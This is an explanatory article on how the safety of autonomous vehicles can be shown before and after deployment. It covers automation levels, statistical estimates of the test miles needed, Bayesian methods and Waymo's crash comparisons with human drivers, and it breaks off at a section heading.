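# Verifying the safety of autonomous vehicles before deployment

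## What has to be shown before a car drives without a human

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck that can drive on public roads without a person steering, braking or watching the traffic. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Waymo already runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and by August 2026 they had covered more than 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

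Before an autonomous car first drives with nobody at the wheel, its developer has to decide that it is safe enough, and in some places a regulator does too. This decision is hard to make well because serious crashes are so rare per mile that a company can run a test fleet for years and learn little about them. The ADS also depends on software that engineers train on examples, and nobody has a full written description of correct behavior for much of what that software does.

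### Who is driving

*J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines the six levels of driving automation that much of the industry uses, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Level 1 is driver assistance, such as cruise control that adapts to the car ahead. With Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, the human must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 system doesn't need constant supervision under its specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and step in on request. Level 4 systems, such as Waymo's taxis, do all the driving under certain conditions without human supervision. A Level 5 vehicle would do so under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless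 cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the freeway and Level 0 in town. A level describes the role the designers intended, so a higher level does not mean a safer car. The level stays the same however people use the feature, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

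The "certain conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which an ADS is meant to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighborhood in good weather. Any claim that an ADS is safe is a claim about its ODD, so evidence from sunny Phoenix may be of little use in judging whether it is safe in snowy Boston.

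Removing the human supervisor changes what the developer has to show. In a Level 2 car, a software error causes a crash only if the human fails to correct it in time. Safety therefore depends on both the software and the human, who has weaknesses too. IIHS points out that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. At Level 4, no one is there to correct the errors a supervisor would have caught. The ADS also takes over tasks that few people think of as driving, such as recognizing that fog has become too thick for the ODD or that a sensor has failed, and bringing the car to a safe stop.

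Supervised testing gives only indirect evidence of how a car would drive without a human. When a test driver takes the wheel, engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes this practice. Waymo argues that a system matures only once it is solely responsible for the driving. This view favors Waymo, which has already logged many driverless miles, and it doesn't explain how to justify the first of those miles.

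### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is traveling at 25 miles per hour along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car covers about 11 meters every second, so each tenth of a second of delay uses up more than a meter of braking room. In the classical modular design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes step by step, separate pieces of software handle separate parts of the job:

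1. Sensing (not learned). Cameras record the scene in color. Lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and radar tracks speed and copes better with rain and fog. The earliest trace of the pedestrian may be a strip of coat and a few laser returns beside the van's bumper.
2. Perception (learned). The software combines the sensor data, and a neural network turns it into a list of objects with positions and velocities. One entry should now read "pedestrian."
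3. Prediction (usually learned). Another model forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The pedestrian will probably keep walking into the lane, but might step back.
4. Planning (once mostly hand-written rules, now increasingly learned). The software computes a path and a speed that avoid the forecast positions: brake hard, or brake and move left if that lane is empty.
5. Control (usually not learned). Conventional software converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

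An early mistake can pass through all the later steps. If perception merges the strip of coat with the van, the prediction model has no pedestrian to track, the planner maintains the car's speed, and the brakes work but receive no command. An engineer who tested prediction, planning and control separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

Some developers add a check before the car acts on a plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its learned model generates. In a later account, Waymo adds that the layer tests each path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and is itself AI-based, so the layer also needs evidence that it works.

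### One network instead of several

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single trained system. The narrowest version takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. During training, engineers compare the output with good driving and adjust the whole network to reduce the difference, without defining pedestrians as a category.

End-to-end training is attractive because separate modules fit together badly. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune a perception module to a detection score only weakly connected to planning. Such a score might count a missed pedestrian on the far sidewalk and one in front of the bumper as equal errors. Training every module toward the final driving task lets the last step correct the earlier ones.

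End-to-end designs make it harder for outsiders, and for the developers themselves, to see why the car did what it did. In a modular car, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the object list. A pure end-to-end car may have no such list, leaving the engineer to observe only whether the car braked. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as a particular problem of the end-to-end approach.

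Real systems now fall between the two. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if it is trained to improve the final driving plan, even if it still produces recognizable objects and maps along the way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla and Wayve, a British startup, favor one large network, while Waymo uses three large components and trains them together. Waymo argues for keeping components partly because its engineers know what each one should produce and can test it separately. The article suggests that both camps exaggerate their differences, and notes that Wayve's diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system." For judging safety, the label matters less than which intermediate results an engineer can inspect and whether those results actually determine what the car does.

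### Verification, validation and the missing requirement

Engineers divide the work of checking a system into verification and validation. Verification means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that a system that meets them is safe in the world where people will use it.

A car can meet its safety requirement and still hit someone. Suppose the car must detect any visible pedestrian within 40 meters and begin braking within 0.3 seconds. A test team can measure that, and the car may pass every time. But at 25 miles per hour it needs roughly 12 meters to stop on a dry road, so it could hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 8 meters ahead. The fault lies in the requirement, which should have made the car slow down before it reached the van. Verification would never reveal this, because it only checks whether the car meets the requirement.

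For most car parts, engineers can write down the requirement. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain airbags, which must work in well-defined conditions that a laboratory can recreate to measure inflation time across a range of temperatures and impacts. Ordinary software testing also depends on a clear requirement, because the tester must know the right output for a given input to find cases where the program produces something else.

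The requirement "detect any visible pedestrian" is hard to write precisely because it must specify which combinations of millions of pixel values and laser returns contain a pedestrian. Defining a pedestrian as an upright shape between one and two meters tall, with two legs, moving at walking pace, excludes a wheelchair user, a child crouching to pick up a ball, someone carrying a mattress, and a person lying in the road. It also includes a mannequin, and perhaps the life-size figure in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Each correction to the definition creates new exceptions, and words like "leg" must be defined in pixels as well.

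Developers avoid having to define a pedestrian by collecting many images, having people mark the pedestrians, and training a network until its answers agree with the marks. The network is a learned component, a part of the ADS whose behavior comes from data rather than written rules. The collection of examples is the closest thing it has to a complete requirement, and no collection contains every pedestrian. Developers can measure how often the component is right on images held back from training, but the score applies only to streets and people like those in the collection.

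Planning is similarly hard to specify. For example, a car must decide how long to wait for someone who hesitates at the curb and how far it may cross the center line to give that person room. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company abandoned explicit modules because "codifying human values was really difficult." Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the same publication that nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver.

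A developer can still write requirements around a learned component. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that engineers lacked the means to prove a machine-learning system's design correct, but that a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, can avoid learned functions and go through conventional verification. Better proof tools help more with such a subsystem than with pedestrian detection, because a proof needs a precise requirement and correct detection is hard to define precisely.

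### How safe human drivers are

If no document defines correct driving, one alternative is to compare an ADS's crash rate with the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Kalra and Paddock's best-known calculation of how much test driving an ADS would need used US figures for 2013. The table shows them alongside the 2024 figures from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

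| Per 100 million miles | 2013 | 2024 | Miles per event at the 2013 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 1.19 | about 92 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 74 | about 1.3 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 188 | about 530,000 |

The 2024 crash rate is NHTSA's 6.18 million police-reported crashes divided by 3,294 billion miles. In 2016, NHTSA changed how it samples crashes, so the injury and crash figures for the two years are only roughly comparable.

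The most recent official death rate is 1.02 per 100 million miles for January to June 2026, published on November 10 in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so the full-year estimate for 2025 is a better comparison with 2013. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts that estimate at 1.10. The target has hardly changed in twelve years, although it rose as high as 1.38 in 2021.

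When humans drive, a death occurs only once in tens of millions of miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths before launch. Less serious crashes are frequent enough to count, but IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock adjust for this, which raises the 2013 rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A company that reports every minor crash will therefore look less safe than it is when compared with police figures.

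National averages also obscure large differences between states. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, the death rate was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. An ADS that drives in only one city needs a benchmark from that city's roads.

### What "safe enough" could mean

The least demanding common standard is that the ADS should drive at least as safely as the average human driver. That average includes drunk drivers, and alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30 percent of US road deaths in 2024, according to NHTSA. A sober, careful driver might fairly object to a machine that only matches it. The average also does not distinguish between the people who get hurt. An ADS could protect its passengers so well that its overall death rate was lower than that of human drivers, even though it killed more pedestrians. Still, a fleet only slightly safer than average would save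 lives if it replaced average drivers, so holding it back could lead to avoidable deaths.

Others want autonomous cars to be safer than human drivers by a wide margin. Proposals range from twice as safe to more than 100 times as safe, and Zhao and colleagues cite engineering goals of 100 and 1,000 times. At a hundredth of the 2024 death rate, with the same mileage, the United States would have had about 390 road deaths that year instead of 39,254. A margin allows for errors in the benchmark and for the public's lower tolerance of machine mistakes. But it takes longer to show that a fleet has met a higher goal, because failures are rarer.

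Another standard sets no fixed crash rate and requires the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo states that it releases a new version of its driver only after confirming this through its safety framework. Under such a standard, a known and fixable tendency to miss wheelchair users could block a launch even if the fleet's total crash rate were excellent. The standard can also be applied before the cars have driven enough miles for statistical evidence. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and that is often the company that wants to launch. Safety standards such as UL 4600 are meant to make that judgment more rigorous.

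Statistical calculations, fleet crash records and investigations of individual crashes provide evidence from the road. Developers and researchers add data audits, experiments on corner cases (rare objects or situations that the system may handle wrongly), simulation, track tests and mathematical proofs. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

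## Statistical calculations of the test miles needed

In the US in 2013, one person died for about every 92 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles an autonomous fleet would have to drive to support each of three claims a developer might make: that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate, that the developer knows the fleet's rate to within 20 percent, and that the fleet is safer than human drivers by some margin. Their formulas assume that every mile is an independent trial with the same small chance of a death.

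### Driving without a death

A test requires the fewest miles if nobody dies during it. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving that mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 90 percent chance of covering 10 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

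The developer has to keep driving until a clean record would be surprising for a car no better than a human. If C is the confidence level, that point comes when Rⁿ has fallen to 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − C) is almost exactly −3, and for such rare events ln(R) is practically equal to −F. The formula comes down to three divided by the failure rate. For deaths, F is 0.0000000109 and n is 275 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

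The 95 percent confidence level means that a fleet exactly at the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a death. It does not mean that the fleet has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. That would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly at the human rate would then pass half the time. If one person dies during the test, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

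Better analysis of the same miles does not help much, as a short proof in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows. If a car has an accident with probability p in each sample of driving, it will have one accident on average in 1/p samples. The chance of seeing none in that many samples is (1 − p) to the power 1/p, which is at least 13.5 percent and close to 37 percent when p is tiny. A record with no accidents is identical to that of a car that never has them, so any fixed procedure for judging records must give both cars the same result. Reducing the chance of this confusion to 5 percent takes three times as many samples, which is the factor of three in Kalra and Paddock's result.

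Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They assumed that human drivers cause one death per million hours of driving, or per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They argued that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Their rounded death rate for human drivers is about three times the real one, so the real distances are even longer. The result suited them because they went on to propose a formal driving rule as an alternative to mileage, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

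### Measuring the rate, and beating the human one

A test fleet that drives without a death gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, the developer has to observe deaths. If the fleet has x deaths, chance alone makes that number vary by about √x, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of x. For a margin of 20 percent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. Nobody would run this test, because at the human death rate the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill 96 people to complete it.

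Safety also gets harder to measure as cars improve, because the formula requires 96 deaths whatever the true death rate is. A car ten times safer than a human driver would have to drive 88 billion miles to reach that number.

For the comparison with humans, let H be the human death rate and suppose the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A. Over n miles, human drivers would be expected to cause Hn deaths and the fleet AHn fewer. That gap has to be larger than the chance variation in the fleet's own count. For 95 percent confidence in a one-sided test, it must be at least z = 1.645 times the square root of that count. Solving for n gives

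n = (z² / H) × (1 − A) / A²

For a 20 percent improvement this comes to 4.97 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock round to 5 billion. (Some press pages misprint it as 500 billion.) Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. But the fleet's count will be above its expected value about half the time, and then the car fails the test even though it is 20 percent better. The test's power, meaning the chance of passing when the improvement is real, is therefore 50 percent. Raising the power to 80 percent changes z to 1.645 + 0.842 and increases the distance to 11 billion miles.

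Because the formula divides by A squared, small improvements take an enormous number of miles to show. A 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles at 80 percent power. A car that halves the death rate needs roughly 1.1 billion, though the approximation is crude there because it assumes more than 30 deaths and only about six would be expected. It is therefore easier to show that a much safer car is better than a human driver, but harder to establish the car's actual death rate.

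The table lists Kalra and Paddock's main results. The times are for an imaginary fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, covering about 22 million miles a year.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
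| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20 percent better than humans, 80 percent power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A large fleet can drive the miles needed to test its injury and crash rates. Waymo has driven 200 million miles, more than any of these tests requires, although it drove most of those miles after launch. A low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if the fleet's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, and that can't be determined from the crash count alone.

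### Fleet size and the human rate

The 400 years in the table assume a fleet of only 100 cars. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, asked why the fleet should be so small and called the 400-year figure "just silly." If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

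His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking a different question. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that they were asking what could justify mass operation in the first place. A developer with 100,000 cars on the road has already made the decision that the test was supposed to inform. Strigini compared this with certifying airliners. Regulators can see in hindsight that most types have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be an exception.

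Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that their figures are too low in another respect, because they treat the human rate as a known number. One year's deaths are only a sample from which to estimate how dangerous human driving is, and researchers disagree about how many injuries and crashes go unreported. The rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars got better at protecting people. With the 2024 rate of 1.19, the 275 million miles become about 252 million. A test that treated the human rate as uncertain would need more miles and more deaths.

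Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same discussion, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, for example by comparing their own low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. He calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated, mostly because of assumptions like its choice of benchmark.

### The same problem in aircraft software

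Reliability researchers had met this problem long before, in aviation. The usual requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect working allows an observer to expect next. Suppose the software has run for a time T without failing and the observer has no other knowledge of it. They showed that the chance of its running for a further time t without failing is

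T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must already have seen a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an early version of their 1993 journal article. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

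The target for cars is a few hundred times less strict than the aviation figure, since the human death rate works out at one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. The limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing someone can do and on what they already have good reason to believe about the system. Readers have sometimes credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, but they denied having set one in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

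### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change during the test. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argue that if a single line of the planning software changes after 30 billion miles, the test must start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. Chambers applies the same rule to a changed parameter in a neural network. If a developer updated its cars weekly, the 100-car fleet would go through about 650 versions during its 12.5-year test.

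Fixing a fault also changes the software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, expect that repeating a full road campaign before every periodic update would be unaffordable, even for a developer that had managed one.

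Throwing away the whole record after every update seems excessive, though, since most updates are meant to improve the car and leave most of its behavior unchanged. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked out when the old record may still count. The assessor needs good reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one *however safe the old one was*. An added safety monitor could meet this condition if it can prevent failures but not cause new ones, since the new car's failures are then a subset of the old car's.

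If the condition is loosened to say only that systems of the new type are usually at least as safe as systems of the old type, more clean driving by the old car can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because it becomes more likely that the old car was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

Even under the stricter condition, until the new version has driven, the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm, however far the old version has driven without incident. If one such change in twenty does harm, the limit is 95 percent.

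Retraining a learned component is harder to fit into this scheme than adding a monitor. A retrained network may recognize more wheelchair users but fewer cyclists, and nobody can show from its structure that it fails only where the old network did. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this lack of explainability probably rules out using data from earlier versions to support claims about learned components.

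Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered how much a car's safe driving through the winter counts as evidence that it will be safe in the same city in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter scenarios (short traffic situations) without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays fixed in this example, and they leave software updates to future work.

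### Many rare hazards

Suppose an ADS has 20 unrelated flaws, each causing an average of one death per billion miles. Each flaw alone causes deaths at less than a tenth of the human rate, but together they cause one every 50 million miles, almost twice the rate of human drivers. A road test of 10 million miles would still end without a death about four times out of five, leaving engineers no fatal crash to help them find the flaws.

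More testing doesn't necessarily solve this. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that both run into a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, and engineers perfectly fix every kind of surprise it meets.

| | Car with fewer, commoner hazards | Car with many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
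| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | all, about 10 times each | about 1,000, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises before the fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | none left, with luck | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test. Fixing the causes makes the first car much safer, but the second is barely safer after a thousand successful repairs, because 99 percent of its hazards never appeared. Statisticians say that such a set of hazards has a heavy tail, meaning that the rare kinds are so numerous that together they make up much of the risk.

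It is uncertain whether real roads are like this, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Data from ordinary software give some reason to think they are. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also followed the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold, since testers tend to find the frequent faults first.

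Koopman's example also assumes that each repair helps with only one kind of surprise. This may be too pessimistic for learned components, because training a network on people carrying mattresses might also help it with people carrying doors. If repairs do generalize in this way, which the developer would have to show, a billion miles would yield more than a 1 percent improvement.

### Adding what the developer already knows

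The calculations so far use no evidence from before the road tests. In practice, engineers will have analyzed the design, run simulations and built in safeguards, so they'll have some confidence in the car before it reaches a public road. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such confidence with new evidence. It starts with a probability distribution over possible death rates, called the prior, and updates it as test miles accumulate.

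No engineer can honestly assign a probability to every possible death rate. Textbooks suggest convenient priors, but when the test produces few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on which prior the assessor chose. Zhao and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the car meets our engineering goal," and the method finds the prior consistent with that statement that gives the lowest final confidence.

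In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, but the test only has to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior puts all 90 percent on a car that only just meets the goal and the other 10 percent on a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, since that is the unsafe car that testing is least likely to detect.

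The rest is a matter of odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favor of the safe car and needs 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. Every mile without a death shifts the odds slightly, because the dangerous car was more likely to have killed someone by then. The distance is

n = ln(odds needed / odds at the start) / (difference between the two death rates)

which gives ln(19/9) divided by about 0.0000000108, or 69 million miles. That saves 206 million of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The 100-car fleet would finish in a little over three years.

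The method requires more miles than a calculation without a prior if the assessor's initial confidence is below about 50 percent. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent confident (odds of 1 to 9) needs 476 million miles.

The method does reduce the test miles needed, but mostly because of the assessor's prior confidence. The assessor in the example begins 90 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human, and ends 95 percent sure that it is no worse than one. If the assessor had begun at 95 percent, the formula would have required no miles. No amount of driving without incident can justify a claim stricter than the original goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

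A strong prior can also increase the miles needed if someone dies in the test. One death raises the theorem's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million by the ordinary method. The worst prior now puts the 90 percent on a nearly perfect car, which would almost never be involved in a death. For a longer test with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues get 79 billion miles, while the ordinary method gives 5 billion. They argue that the difference is in the interest of public safety.

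Zhao and colleagues would base the 90 percent confidence in such a safe car mainly on a simple safety subsystem with no learned functions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, doubt that this would work for ordinary cars on public roads. The subsystem may miss a subtle hazard, or detect it but have no safe response. Its effectiveness also depends on the particular car, because it has to handle the situations that car's main system gets into. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that how to support a prior strong enough for the safety levels people want is an "unsolved problem".

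The road evidence can also be misleading. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it braked unnecessarily or let a dangerous maneuver through. They found that without this detail, even conservative calculations can give dangerously optimistic results.

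The method is more practical for modest claims. Zhao and colleagues mention vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where a developer might only need to show a failure rate below one per thousand miles. With a 90 percent prior, this takes under 1,000 failure-free miles, while the ordinary method takes two to three times as many.

### Launching with less than full confidence

A developer can also make a smaller claim about the car. Bishop and his co-authors propose first estimating the chance of getting through a limited period, such as the next year, without an accident caused by the ADS, and leaving the long-run death rate for later. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 9 million miles without an accident, with nothing else known about it, has a 90 percent chance of driving another million without one. The 100-car fleet would drive that million miles in about 17 days.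 If it has no accident in that time, the longer record justifies a claim about a slightly longer period.

Bishop and colleagues call this process confidence bootstrapping, and they use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how quickly a fleet may grow without exceeding a chosen level of risk. As the fleet grows, it uses up its permitted miles faster, so the same evidence supports fewer months of driving.

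Koopman and Wagner start from the same circular problem, that only deployment can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. Their "positive trust balance" would let a developer launch when the evidence supports an *expectation* that the car is safe enough, even if the margin of error still includes unacceptable outcomes. The developer must have tested as much as is practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, and established a strong safety culture. After launch, it must track near misses and correct their causes without waiting for deaths to accumulate. Near misses are useful because they are usually far more common than crashes.

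Koopman and Wagner rule out launching a poor car on the promise that updates will fix it. Their approach still accepts some chance that the first cars will drive worse than humans, and pedestrians and other drivers share that risk without having agreed to it. It also relies on the developer to search thoroughly for problems with its own product. Each correction changes the software, so the developer has to decide again how much of the old record still applies.

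## Crash records of driverless fleets already in service

Several companies have launched driverless taxis without first driving billions of test miles, and the largest US fleet has now driven far enough for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes its record on a safety page that it updates about every three months. Through June 2026, the page covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. (The cars often have no rider either.)

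Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 55 more crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (a 95 percent reduction for Waymo), 357 more that set off an airbag (82 percent), and 841 more that injured anyone (82 percent). Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows its injury crashes by area.

| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
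|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of Waymo's advantage in a given city therefore depends heavily on how it calculates the benchmark.

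### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of crashes in police records from the counties where it operates by official estimates of the miles people drive there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its taxis have driven too little for a comparison.

A fair comparison also has to count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that collides with a human-driven car adds one crashed vehicle to its fleet's record, so the fleet should be compared with human drivers on crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

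The next step corrects for crashes that human drivers don't report. Waymo uses NHTSA's national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits may differ between cities. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

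Finally, Waymo adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 80 percent of its driving downtown, its fair benchmark is 5.2, the average those human drivers would have with the fleet's mix of streets. Waymo does this calculation with small map cells and publishes its mileage in each so that others can check the result. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

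Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police statistics also leave out vehicles that weren't hit. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves some harm uncounted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash in which a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash isn't counted.

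### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark is an average of human driving, so it includes drunk drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a reliable local crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. It argues that this average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars affect current road safety. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful driver.

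Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. In a study Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, so it will have fewer injury crashes than a human-driven car even if it crashes as often. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

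Critics also object that Waymo supplies much of the evidence about itself. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, write that only the operator has the mileage data needed for a good comparison, but it also has an interest in the result. They call for transparent methods and independent replication, though they don't consider such analyses invalid. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of US insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

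### Three serious crashes where 57 were expected

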